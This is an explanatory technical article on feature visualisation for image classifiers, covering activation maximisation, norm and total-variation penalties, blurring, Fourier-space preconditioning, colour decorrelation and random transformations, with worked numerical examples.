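# Feature visualisation by activation maximisation: why it fails on deeper networks and what magnitude constraints change

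## How an image is optimised to show what a network has learned

Feature visualisation is a way of studying a trained neural network by making pictures of what its parts respond to. A researcher picks one part of the network, starts from an image of random noise and lets an optimiser alter the pixels until that part responds strongly. If this works, the final image shows what the part has learned to detect, such as fur or the shiny skin of a bell pepper. This optimisation is called activation maximisation, and Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Neuroscientists had already used a similar method, but they chose the images themselves instead of having a computer generate them. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), describes how Hubel and Wiesel showed a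 cat various images in the 1950s while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a certain angle.

Activation maximisation produced striking pictures from the image classifiers of the mid-2010s, but on deeper networks built since then the same techniques tend to produce noise. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) proposed a remedy, MACO, which fixes part of the image's frequency content before the optimisation begins.

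### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes an image and outputs a score for each of its classes. One example is VGG, the network described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), which takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides small filters, three pixels by three, across the image. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it, and a function called ReLU replaces negative sums with zero. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that maps where the filter's pattern occurs. Each number in the grid is the activation of one neuron. Each later layer does the same to the channels of the layer before it, and the number of channels grows from 64 in the first layer to 512 near the top. After some layers, a pooling step shrinks the grids by keeping only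 the largest number in each two-by-two square.

The last layer holds 1,000 numbers, one for each class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: if $S_k$ is the logit of class $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the filters, so that the network's probabilities fit the labels of 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Nobody specifies what the channels in the middle of the network should detect, so researchers have to find out after training.

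A unit, meaning the part of the network under study, can be a neuron, a channel, a logit or a mixture of neurons. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe each possible combination of activations in a layer as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this activation space is a weighted combination of neurons, and it can be visualised in the same way as a single neuron. When they added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, the optimiser produced a black and white mosaic. Random directions also often gave readable pictures, though less often than single neurons did.

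Besides VGG, which has 16 to 19 layers of weights, four networks matter for what follows:

- GoogLeNet, also known as Inception-V1, comes from *Going deeper with convolutions* by Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014). It has 22 layers and uses filters of several sizes.
- ResNet goes up to 152 layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, made such depth trainable by having each block of layers compute a correction that the network adds to the block's own input.
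- ViT, the vision transformer, cuts the image into patches that do not overlap, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers, a token. A 224-pixel image gives 196 tokens. In every later layer each token can draw on all the others.
- FlexiViT is a ViT that Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *FlexiViT*, trained with a new random patch size at every step, between 8 and 48 pixels, so that a single set of weights works at many sizes.

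Early work on visualisation also relied on AlexNet, an eight-layer network of 2012, and on its near-copy CaffeNet.

### Climbing the gradient

Take a trained network, leave its weights alone, and write $L(x)$ for the response of the chosen unit to an image $x$. The task is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x L(x)$$

that is, the image for which the response is largest. For a unit in the first layer, before the ReLU, one can write the answer down. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, so among all images of a given overall size the best one is proportional to the filter itself. Without a limit on size there is no best image at all, since doubling every pixel value doubles the weighted sum. Erhan and colleagues therefore included such a limit in their statement of the problem: $\|x\| = \rho$ for some fixed number $\rho$.

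Further up, the response passes through many layers of sums and ReLUs, and no formula gives the answer. The function has many local peaks, and the practical course is to climb one of them. For VGG, the procedure runs like this:

1. Fill a 224 by 224 image with random values.
2. Run the image through the network and read off $L(x)$.
3. Work backwards from that number to the pixels by backpropagation. This gives the gradient $\partial L/\partial x$, a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each of the three colour values of each pixel. Each number is the rate at which $L$ would rise if that value rose slightly.
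4. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises $L$: $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\partial L/\partial x$, where $\eta$ sets the step size.
5. Return to step 2 with the new image, and stop when $L$ hardly rises any more or after a set number of rounds.

Training a network uses the same backward calculation, but changes the weights and keeps the images fixed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) states the problem and the image update in nearly the same words as the 2009 report.

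In the first trials, Erhan and colleagues used two types of network with three hidden layers, trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12 patches of natural photographs. After each step they rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the training examples. Units in the upper layers produced corners, gratings and shapes like half-formed digits. They ran the optimisation from nine random starting images, and most starts led to roughly the same picture, which surprised them because the function isn't guaranteed to have a single peak. With 20-by-20 patches, different starts no longer led to the same picture. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the greater variety of the larger patches was the cause. They thought it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a high-layer unit once images grew, but had some hope for convolutional networks, the type to which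 VGG belongs.

### Choosing what to maximise

The loop is the same for every target except for $L$. If $L$ is a single neuron, the optimiser alters only the pixels that can affect that neuron, which for a lower layer means a small window of the image. If $L$ is a whole channel, summed over all positions, every part of the image affects $L$ and the same pattern may appear throughout. Olah and colleagues used the channel version for most of their pictures. Maximising a whole layer produces the well-known DeepDream images.

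To visualise a class such as "ostrich", one can maximise either its logit or its probability. The probability can rise without any added evidence for the class. Suppose a network knows three classes and gives each a logit of 2, so that each has a probability of one third. An image that leaves the first logit at 2 and lowers the other two to −3 raises the first class's probability to almost 99 per cent. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who made the first such class images for ImageNet classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the logit. They also tried the probability, but the images were less clear. Olah and colleagues found the same but were less sure why, since it may simply be harder to optimise through the softmax function.

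Maximising the logit also has a drawback. An image that raises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the one for "impala" too, perhaps even further, because the two antelopes look alike. Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that such an image may miss whatever is special to hartebeests. Maximising the probability favours those distinguishing features. The logit is therefore the better target for finding what counts as evidence for a class, and the probability for finding what distinguishes it from similar classes.

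### Why not just look at photographs?

A much easier way to learn what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. These dataset examples are also real images.

Photographs are also ambiguous. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, a researcher cannot tell from the photograph alone whether the bird or the branch caused the response. Looking at more photographs may not help, because birds often sit on branches. Olah and colleagues argue for optimisation mainly because it separates what causes the response from what merely accompanies the cause. The optimisation loop changes a pixel only if the change alters the unit's response, so if branches have no effect on the unit, the gradient does not push the image towards containing one. Optimisation is also more flexible, because a researcher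 can use it to find how an image would have to change for a second neuron to respond too, even if no photograph in the collection fits.

A single optimised image may show only one side of a unit. A classifier, for example, has to recognise a grocery store both from a row of apples and from its front seen across a car park. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) call these sides facets. They argue that ordinary activation maximisation either settles on one facet or mixes several into an image with the wrong colours and stray parts of objects. New random starts help little because they often lead to the same picture. Instead, they sorted the training photographs of a class into ten clusters, averaged 15 photographs from each, and started a separate optimisation from each average. For "bell pepper", this gave separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers.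 However, the method relies on the training photographs, so it gives up some of the independence from the dataset that made optimisation attractive.

A single image can mislead about quite simple units as well. Olah and colleagues optimised an image for one channel of GoogLeNet, and the result looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. They then optimised several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but all had fur texture. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this pattern, including a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, a combination that no single image could represent.

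Dataset examples can have this problem too, since the nine photographs with the strongest responses may all show the same facet. But dataset examples can also show what produces weak and middling responses, while optimisation shows only the extreme. Both kinds of evidence were needed to find the answer in the dog-fur case. Researchers have since tested which kind helps people more, and a later section covers the results.

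### What happens without constraints

The argument from causes depends on the optimiser raising the response by producing the sort of thing that raises it in photographs. Without added constraints, it usually doesn't. Nguyen and colleagues show in their survey that maximising CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output from a random start, with no other conditions, produces an image of fine, garish noise in which people can see no pepper. The network still classifies it as a bell pepper, and the unit responds strongly.

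Olah and colleagues found that careful tuning of the step size did not remove these fine patterns. After a very long run, some of what the neuron genuinely detects tends to appear, but the patterns still dominate the image. They connect the effect with adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies because of a small, deliberate change. When optimisation starts from a photograph of a school bus instead of random noise, such a change can make the network label it "ostrich". A later section discusses the causes of the patterns, which lie partly in the design of the networks.

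### Waves, magnitude and phase

"Fine noise" has an exact meaning in terms of the Fourier spectrum, which is the image written as a sum of waves. Take a single row of eight grey pixels, numbered $n = 0$ to $7$, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let

$$b_n = 0.5 + r\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{8} + \varphi\right)$$

The frequency $k$ is the number of times the wave rises and falls across the row. The magnitude $r$ is the wave's strength, and the phase $\varphi$ determines where its crests lie. With $k=1$, $r=0.4$ and $\varphi=0$, the pixels are 0.9, 0.78, 0.5, 0.22, 0.1, 0.22, 0.5, 0.78. The row is bright at the left, dark in the middle, and brighter again towards the right. Changing the phase to $\pi$, half a turn, moves the bright spot to the middle without changing the contrast. Reducing the magnitude to 0.1 fades the bright spot without moving it. With $k=4$ and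 the original magnitude and phase, the pixels alternate between 0.9 and 0.1, which is the highest frequency a row of eight pixels can hold.

A whole image works in the same way, except that the waves run in every orientation. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ gives one complex number for each wave, $z = re^{i\varphi}$, where $r$ is the magnitude and $\varphi$ is the phase. The inverse transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves back up into pixels. Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and shade, while high frequencies carry edges, fine texture and grain. Natural photographs contain comparatively little high-frequency content, but the bell pepper noise contains a great deal.

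A sharp edge in an image appears where waves of many frequencies line up. If one scrambles the phases but keeps every magnitude, the waves no longer line up and the edge turns into a cloudy texture. Fel and colleagues cite psychophysical experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended far more on phase than on magnitude, and MACO builds on that finding.

### Two standards for a picture

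A visualisation can be judged on whether it is interpretable and whether it is faithful. It is interpretable if a person can tell from it what the unit responds to. The best test is whether someone who has seen the visualisation can predict which new photographs will activate the unit. A visualisation is faithful if it shows what makes the unit respond on the images that people actually give the network, which for a classifier are mostly photographs.

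An optimised image can be easy to interpret without reflecting what the unit does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced such images by adding a few units to Inception-V1. Optimisation then produced the Mona Lisa for a unit whose behaviour on photographs had hardly changed. Images can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the network. If a second network, trained to generate realistic images, helps produce the picture, Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts came from the unit and which from the second network.

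A picture can also be faithful to what a unit responds to and still teach most viewers nothing. This would happen if the unit responded to a faint texture in photographs that people never notice, and the picture reproduced that texture exactly.

The bell pepper noise is harder to classify because the literature uses "faithful" in more than one sense. Fel and colleagues apply the word to any method whose pictures depend on the network alone, with no outside model of what images look like. The noise meets that definition, since only CaffeNet shaped it, but it does not meet the one used here. Photographs of peppers contain almost none of the pattern, so it cannot explain their high scores.

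## Limits on image size and roughness: norm constraints, penalties and blurring

Plain optimisation does not keep the image close to anything a camera could record, so researchers added limits. The oldest ones restrict either the overall magnitude of the pixel values or the differences between neighbouring pixels. Limiting the magnitude does very little to reduce noise, while limiting the differences reduces noise but also removes real detail.

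### The best image of a given size

A unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $L(x) = w\cdot x$, has no best image unless something limits the image's size. Its gradient is $w$ everywhere, so each step of the loop adds $\eta w$ to the image.

The usual measure of an image's size is its norm, $\|x\| = \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$. The square of the norm is the image's energy. Suppose the norm has to equal some number $\rho$. The weighted sum is also

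$$w\cdot x = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the weights, both taken as vectors. Since $\|w\|$ and $\|x\|$ cannot change, only the angle is free. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the image points in the same direction as the weights, so

$$x^* = \rho\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}, \qquad L(x^*) = \rho\,\|w\|$$

One can also penalise the norm instead of fixing it, by maximising $w\cdot x - \lambda\|x\|^2$. The gradient, $w - 2\lambda x$, is zero at $x^* = w/(2\lambda)$. This image differs from the norm-constrained one only in contrast, and the two are identical when $\lambda = \|w\|/(2\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the fixed norm. Across units, a norm constraint gives every image the same norm, while a penalty with one shared $\lambda$ gives units with larger weights an image with a larger norm.

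The two limits remain closely related in deeper layers. If the image that maximises the penalised objective has norm $\rho$, no other image of norm $\rho$ can produce a higher response, because it would have the same penalty and therefore a higher objective. In a network made of weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling, the penalty also always stops the image from growing without bound, because the response grows at most in proportion to the image's norm while the penalty grows with its square.

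### An example with two frequencies

Suppose an image consists of two waves, one of low and one of high frequency, with components $(x_{\text{low}}, x_{\text{high}})$ scaled so that its energy is $x_{\text{low}}^2 + x_{\text{high}}^2$. The unit has weight 1 for the low frequency and 3 for the high one, to represent a network that responds strongly to fine patterns. Let $\rho = \sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$, the norm of an image with components 10 and 1. Such an image has 99 per cent of its energy in the low frequency, so it is roughly like a photograph.

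The weights have norm $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, and the formula gives

$$x^* = \frac{\sqrt{101}}{\sqrt{10}}\,(1, 3) \approx (3.18,\ 9.53)$$

with a response of $3.18 + 3\times 9.53 \approx 31.8$. The high frequency now holds 90 per cent of the energy.

The loop reaches this image quickly even from a good starting point. If it starts at (10, 1) with a step size of 1, the first step gives (11, 4), and rescaling to norm 10.05 gives (9.44, 3.43). The high frequency's share of the energy rises from 1 to 12 per cent in this first round, and to 43 per cent after two more. Rescaling shrinks both components by the same factor, so it never undoes the gradient step's shift towards the high frequency.

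A smaller $\rho$ doesn't help either, because halving it halves both components and the share stays at 90 per cent. The norm constraint sets the contrast of the image but doesn't remove the noise.

### Norm limits in practice

Erhan and colleagues limited only the image's norm and let individual pixels go outside the range of their training images. When they forced every pixel of the digit images to stay between 0 and 1, the results were worse. They also doubted that this limit was necessary, since they wanted a picture resembling a filter, which need not be a valid input image.

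For their ImageNet class pictures, Simonyan and colleagues used the penalty, maximising $S_c(I) - \lambda\|I\|_2^2$, where $S_c(I)$ is the logit of class $c$ for image $I$. Their network took images with the average training image subtracted, so an all-zero input represented that average, and the penalty pulled the picture towards it rather than towards black. They started from the all-zero image and added the average back at the end.

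In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) described the class pictures obtained this way as only "slightly discernible". They wrote that unconstrained optimisation tends to produce extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs with no overall layout. A norm limit mainly helps with the extreme values, because one pixel with a value of 10 has as much energy as a hundred pixels with a value of 1. Yosinski and colleagues applied the limit as a decay, multiplying the image by $1-\theta$ after each gradient step, for some small $\theta$. In the two-frequency example, this again shrinks both components equally.

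Norm limits have stayed in use longer in visual neuroscience. Researchers cannot compute a gradient through a living brain, so they train a network to predict how neurons respond and compute the gradient through that. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) did this for the primary visual cortex of five mice in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. They recorded the neurons' responses to 5,000 photographs, trained a small convolutional network on the recordings, and optimised an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. They called these images "most exciting inputs" and showed them to the same mice on later days.

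A high-contrast image may drive a neuron harder whatever it depicts, so Walker and colleagues gave their images the same mean brightness and the same root-mean-square contrast, which is the standard deviation of the pixel values. For an image of $N$ pixels with mean zero, this contrast equals $\|x\|/\sqrt{N}$, so fixing it also fixes the norm. In one mouse, they compared each neuron's most exciting input with the best of 5,000 new photographs, cut to the same region and matched in contrast. The optimised image drew the stronger response from 114 of 150 neurons, and the difference was statistically significant for 52 of them. The photograph drew a significantly stronger response from 11 neurons. The best photograph patches also closely resembled the optimised images.

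Later work on the mouse supports the same conclusion. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) optimised 20 dissimilar images per neuron, each required to reach at least 85 per cent of the model's response to the most exciting input. They then ran more than 41 million crops of photographs through the model. Only 0.006 per cent reached the same threshold, but those crops closely resembled the optimised images.

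This is much better than the bell pepper noise, but the fixed contrast can't be the reason, because Walker and colleagues matched the contrast only after optimisation. During optimisation, they suppressed high frequencies by blurring the image after every step, filtering the gradient, and averaging the gradient over four separately trained networks. Their images were also only 64 by 36 pixels, and the shared part of their network had three convolutional layers, which probably leaves less room for noise than a deep classifier does.

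Other studies of the visual system apply the norm limit inside the optimisation loop. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* describes optimising short video clips for model neurons of the retina, with a norm budget of 30. At each iteration, the researchers multiplied the clip by $30/\|x\|$. One budget covered all 50 frames and both colour channels, so the optimiser could divide the energy among them in any proportion. The researchers also clipped any value outside the range of the training film. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* (2026) reports using a budget of 50 to limit contrast in clips of 40 frames at 36 by 64 pixels. Spread evenly, that budget allows each pixel a value of about 0.16 in the model's units.

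### Total variation

To act on the noise itself, a limit has to treat fine patterns differently from broad ones. Total variation does so by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For each pixel $p$ in each colour channel, let $v_p$ be the difference between its value and that of the pixel below, and $h_p$ the difference between its value and that of the pixel to the right. Then

$$TV(x) = \sum_{p}\sqrt{v_p^2 + h_p^2}$$

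where the sum covers all the colour channels, and the optimiser maximises $L(x) - \lambda_{TV}\,TV(x)$. In a single row of grey pixels, the formula reduces to the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours. Here it is for five rows of eight pixels:

| Row | Pixel values | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Even slope | falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.8 |
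| Smooth wave | 0.9, 0.78, 0.5, 0.22, 0.1, 0.22, 0.5, 0.78 | 1.48 |
| Thin line | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Alternating pixels | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 5.6 |

The penalty is almost four times as large for the alternating pattern as for the smooth wave of the same magnitude, as intended. But it depends only on differences between pixels, so it applies equally to fine patterns that the unit detects. Fur or woven cloth receives about the same penalty as grain of the same contrast. *Feature Visualization* criticises frequency penalties in general for discouraging legitimate features such as edges along with the noise. Total variation penalises a lone edge fairly lightly, no more than a gradual slope between the same two values. The penalty still rises with the edge's contrast and length, so it favours fainter edges and shorter outlines.

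The weight $\lambda_{TV}$ needs tuning. If it is too small, the grain stays, and if it is too large, the image goes flat. Total variation also can't replace a limit on size. Doubling an image's contrast doubles its total variation and, for a linear unit, the response. If the response exceeds the weighted penalty, raising the contrast therefore increases the objective without limit. Adding the same brightness to every pixel doesn't change the total variation. This is a good reason to combine total variation with a norm penalty.

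### Blurring at each step

A blur replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. In a Gaussian blur, the weights fall off with distance along a bell curve of width $\sigma$. The effect on the Fourier spectrum is simple: the blur leaves the phases alone and multiplies the magnitude of each wave by

$$g(f) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

where $f$ is the frequency in cycles per pixel. With $\sigma = 0.5$ pixels, a wave that repeats every eight pixels keeps 93 per cent of its magnitude, and a pattern of alternating pixels keeps 29 per cent.

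Let these be the low and high frequencies of the earlier example, and replace the rescaling with a blur. Each round adds $\eta w$ to the image and then multiplies each component by its own $g$. A component stops changing when $x = g\,(x + \eta w)$, which gives

$$x = \frac{g}{1-g}\,\eta w$$

With a step size of 1, the low component settles at about 12.5 and the high one at about 1.2. The high frequency then has about 1 per cent of the energy, compared with 90 per cent under the norm constraint. *Feature Visualization* describes blurring as equivalent to a norm penalty that differs by frequency. In this example, penalties of the form $\lambda x^2$ would need a weight about thirty times larger on the high frequency than on the low one to give the same result.

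Now suppose that the unit has its weight of 3 because it detects real stripes one pixel wide. The blur still produces the same image, which has almost no stripes and consists mainly of a wave to which the unit responds only weakly. Blurring also turns sharp edges into soft slopes, because it removes the high frequencies that make them sharp.

Blurring has two settings, the width of the blur and how often to apply it. Yosinski and colleagues blurred only every few steps to save computation, reasoning that several narrow blurs add up to one wide blur. They found useful combinations of settings by random search. Each of their regularisation methods helped on its own, and combining them worked better still, though they judged this by eye.

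Walker and colleagues started with a wide blur and narrowed it as optimisation went on. They reasoned that high-frequency noise depends heavily on the random starting image and does most harm early, when it hides the useful part of the gradient. A narrowing blur also lets some fine detail back in once the broad shapes are in place. They chose the strength of their gradient filter by eye too.

### Bilateral filtering

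A bilateral filter is a blur that tries to spare edges. It weights each neighbour by its distance and also by how similar its value is, so that a pixel $p$ gives a neighbour $q$ the weight

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d(p,q)^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_p-x_q)^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right)$$

where $d(p,q)$ is the distance between the two pixels. There are two widths to set, $\sigma_s$ for distance and $\sigma_r$ for brightness. Take $\sigma_r = 0.1$. Across an edge from 0.9 to 0.1, the second factor is practically zero, so the two sides do not mix and the edge stays sharp. Between two pixels that differ by 0.05, it is 0.88, and the filter averages them almost as an ordinary blur would.

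*Feature Visualization* credits Mike Tyka with using this filter for class pictures in 2016, and rates it as slightly better than blurring. Judging from the formula, a likely reason for the small gain is that the filter distinguishes edges only by their contrast, so it smooths away faint texture that may be real and preserves strong noise. In a row of pixels that alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, for example, each pixel differs sharply from its immediate neighbours and matches the ones after them, so the filter leaves the pattern as it is. The filter therefore has to be applied while the noise is still faint, which means filtering often and keeping the gradient steps small compared with $\sigma_r$.

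In their review of these methods, Fel and colleagues call the validity of the smoothed images "debatable". That seems fair for total variation and blurring, since both remove detail according to a general rule about images, regardless of whether the unit under study uses it.

### Penalties on sparse-autoencoder features

The old penalties are still in use. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, applied them to features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are strongly active for any one image. He trained one on the last pooled layer of an 18-layer ResNet, which he had first fine-tuned to sort photographs into ten classes. For a feature with activation $\phi_l(x)$, the optimiser then maximised

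$$\phi_l(x) - \lambda_{L2}\|x\|_2^2 - \lambda_{TV}\,TV(x)$$

For the feature most active on golf balls, the image went from random noise to circular shapes, and then to objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. So a penalty on roughness can leave some fine texture, at least when the feature responds to it strongly and somebody has tuned the penalty weights. But this is one example from a fairly shallow residual network, and the penalties did not produce it alone, because Flovik also shifted, scaled and rotated the image at random at every step, much as in the Fourier method of 2017.

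## Fourier scaling and random transformations: the 2017 recipe

Blurring and roughness penalties suppress fine detail whether or not the unit responds to it. The Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* makes fine detail build up more slowly rather than removing it. It also shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random during optimisation, so that patterns that don't survive these changes stop raising the response. The Fourier scaling grew out of earlier work by Alexander Mordvintsev, who found that evening out the frequencies in the gradient drastically changed the images. Chris Olah reinterpreted this as gradient ascent in different coordinates, with step sizes that adapt to the gradient. Lucid, the software library that accompanied the article, includes both the scaling and the random transformations, as does Lucent, a later version for PyTorch.

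### Optimising waves instead of pixels

In the Fourier method, the optimiser adjusts a list of complex numbers $z$, one for each wave in the image, and computes the pixels from them:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w\odot z)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The list $w$ holds one positive scale per wave, large for low frequencies and small for high ones, and it never changes. (In the previous section, $w$ stood for the weights of a unit.)

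Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, but if that correlation is the same everywhere in the image, the Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated. This makes the waves convenient coordinates, because each can have its own scale. *Feature Visualization* recommends choosing the scales so that all frequencies have equal energy. In photographs, the magnitude of a wave falls roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency $f$, so the usual choice is $w = 1/f$. In Lucent, the user can change the exponent, called the decay power, which is 1 by default.

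Because of the scaling, random starting values with equal spread in $z$ give an image with strong low frequencies and weak high ones, which looks like soft clouds rather than grain.

### How fast each frequency moves

Write $c_k = w_k z_k$ for the coefficient of wave $k$ in the image, and $g_k$ for the gradient of the response with respect to $c_k$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z_k$ is $w_k g_k$, so one step of plain gradient ascent is

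$$z_k \leftarrow z_k + \eta\, w_k g_k$$

Multiplying both sides by $w_k$ gives the change in the image itself:

$$c_k \leftarrow c_k + \eta\, w_k^2 g_k$$

Each step applies the scale twice, once to the gradient going back from the image to $z$ and once to the update going forward from $z$ to the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, the waves along one axis range from 1 to 112 cycles across. With $w=1/f$ and equal gradients, the amplitude of the finest wave changes $112^2 = 12{,}544$ times more slowly than that of the coarsest.

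Suppose there are only two waves, a low-frequency one with $w = 1$ and a high-frequency one with $w = 0.1$, and the network's gradient is three times larger for the high frequency. Plain ascent on pixels would change the high frequency three times as much as the low one. Ascent on $z$ changes it only $3\times 0.1^2 = 0.03$ times as much. But if the gradient is 300 times larger for the high frequency, the ratio of the changes is $300\times 0.01 = 3$, and the noise returns. The scaling divides the high-frequency gradient by a constant, so it can't suppress a large enough gradient.

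### The peaks stay where they were

In optimisation theory, this kind of rescaling is called preconditioning. It changes how fast the optimiser moves in each direction but not which images maximise the objective. Each image corresponds to exactly one $z$, found by dividing its Fourier coefficients by $w$. Since no scale is zero, $w_k g_k$ is zero exactly when $g_k$ is. An image that is a peak in pixel coordinates is therefore also a peak in the new coordinates.

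A weaker high-frequency gradient can also get through if it persists for long enough. Take the unit from the previous section, with weight 1 for the low frequency and 3 for the high one, and subtract a penalty of $0.05\,\|x\|^2$. The best image has components 10 and 30, so the high frequency has 90 per cent of its energy. From an all-zero start, plain ascent on pixels approaches both values at the same rate, and the share is 90 per cent from the first step. With scales of 1 and 0.1 and a step size of 1, ascent on $z$ gives:

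| Steps | Low component | High component | High-frequency share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 10.0 | 29.8 | 90% |

In this example, the scaling limits noise only if the number of steps is also limited. After 5,000 steps the image is almost the same as the one from plain ascent, although a user who stopped after 100 would conclude that the scaling had solved the problem.

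With a real network, the objective has many peaks, so the scaling can also change which one the optimiser climbs. *Feature Visualization* does not settle whether the scaling only reaches the same image sooner or leads to a different one. In its experiments, plain gradient ascent kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so it had not converged and was only slow. But the scaling seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even without other regularisation.

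A Lucid tutorial gives a little evidence for the speed explanation. It visualises one channel of GoogLeNet twice, with 512 steps each time and the library's default transformations. The pixel version reached a response of 809 and the Fourier version 1,191. If the scaling worked only by constraining the image, one would expect the Fourier version to reach the lower response. However, the tutorial tests only one channel, with one run per setting, and the same step size has different effects in the two coordinate systems. *Feature Visualization* warns that such settings make fair comparisons very hard.

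### What Adam changes

The $w^2$ rule holds for plain gradient ascent, but the Fourier method typically uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each number. Adam keeps a running average of each number's recent gradients and divides it by their typical size. If the gradient stays steady, this ratio is close to ±1, so $z_k$ moves by about $\eta$ per step whatever the gradient's size. The wave's coefficient in the image then changes by about $\eta w_k$, which is proportional to $w_k$ rather than $w_k^2$.

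For the example with scales of 1 and 0.1, the change in the high frequency relative to the low one becomes:

| High-to-low gradient ratio | Plain ascent on pixels | Plain ascent on $z$ | Adam on $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 300 | 3 | 0.1 |

So Adam removes the advantage of a very strong high-frequency gradient, but it also speeds up a weak one. How much a wave grows now depends on whether its gradient keeps the same sign. If the sign keeps flipping, the running average stays near zero and the wave's amplitude hardly changes. A wave whose gradient keeps its sign for hundreds of steps continues to grow, and it can catch up once the low frequencies have settled.

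Adam also makes the choice of coordinates more important. Its first step on pixels moves every pixel up or down by the same amount. *Feature Visualization* compares several directions of ascent and finds that this direction contains more high frequencies than the ordinary gradient, while the direction in the scaled Fourier coordinates contains fewer.

### Decorrelating the colours

The Fourier transform deals with correlations between positions, but the three colour values of a pixel are correlated too. In photographs, a pixel with a lot of red usually also has a lot of green and blue, because pixels differ mostly in brightness. Plain ascent does not account for this correlation and readily produces the garish colours of the bell pepper noise.

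The remedy has the same form as the frequency scaling. One measures the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the three colours over the training images and splits it into $\Sigma = AA^{\mathsf T}$, where $A$ is a triangular matrix. This split is the Cholesky decomposition. The optimiser then works on three uncorrelated values $u$, and the colour is $Au$. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the colour, a plain step on $u$ changes the colour by

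$$\eta\,AA^{\mathsf T} g = \eta\,\Sigma g$$

Suppose each colour has a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. A gradient that points only towards red, $g = (1, 0, 0)$, then changes the colour by $\eta\,(1, 0.9, 0.9)$. The pixel gets brighter and only slightly redder. As with frequencies, saturated colours can still form if the gradient keeps pointing towards them.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the colour step. Lucid has separate switches for the frequency scaling and the colour step, but the notebook that reproduces the article's figures turns both on or off together, as does the comparison of 809 with 1,191.

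Finally, Lucent passes every colour value through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This keeps the pixels valid and also limits contrast, so it replaces a norm constraint. The formula $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w\odot z)$ therefore describes the image before the sigmoid is applied. The finished image can contain frequencies that the optimiser never set directly, because the sigmoid flattens the crests of strong waves.

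### Random transformations

The other half of the recipe is transformation robustness. Before each step, the program draws a random transformation $\tau$, such as a small shift or rotation, and applies it to the image. It computes the response to the transformed image and follows the gradient back through the transformation to $z$. Over many steps this approximately maximises the average response,

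$$\max_z\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[L\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w\odot z))\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of allowed transformations. An image only does well here if it excites the unit in nearly all of its transformed versions.

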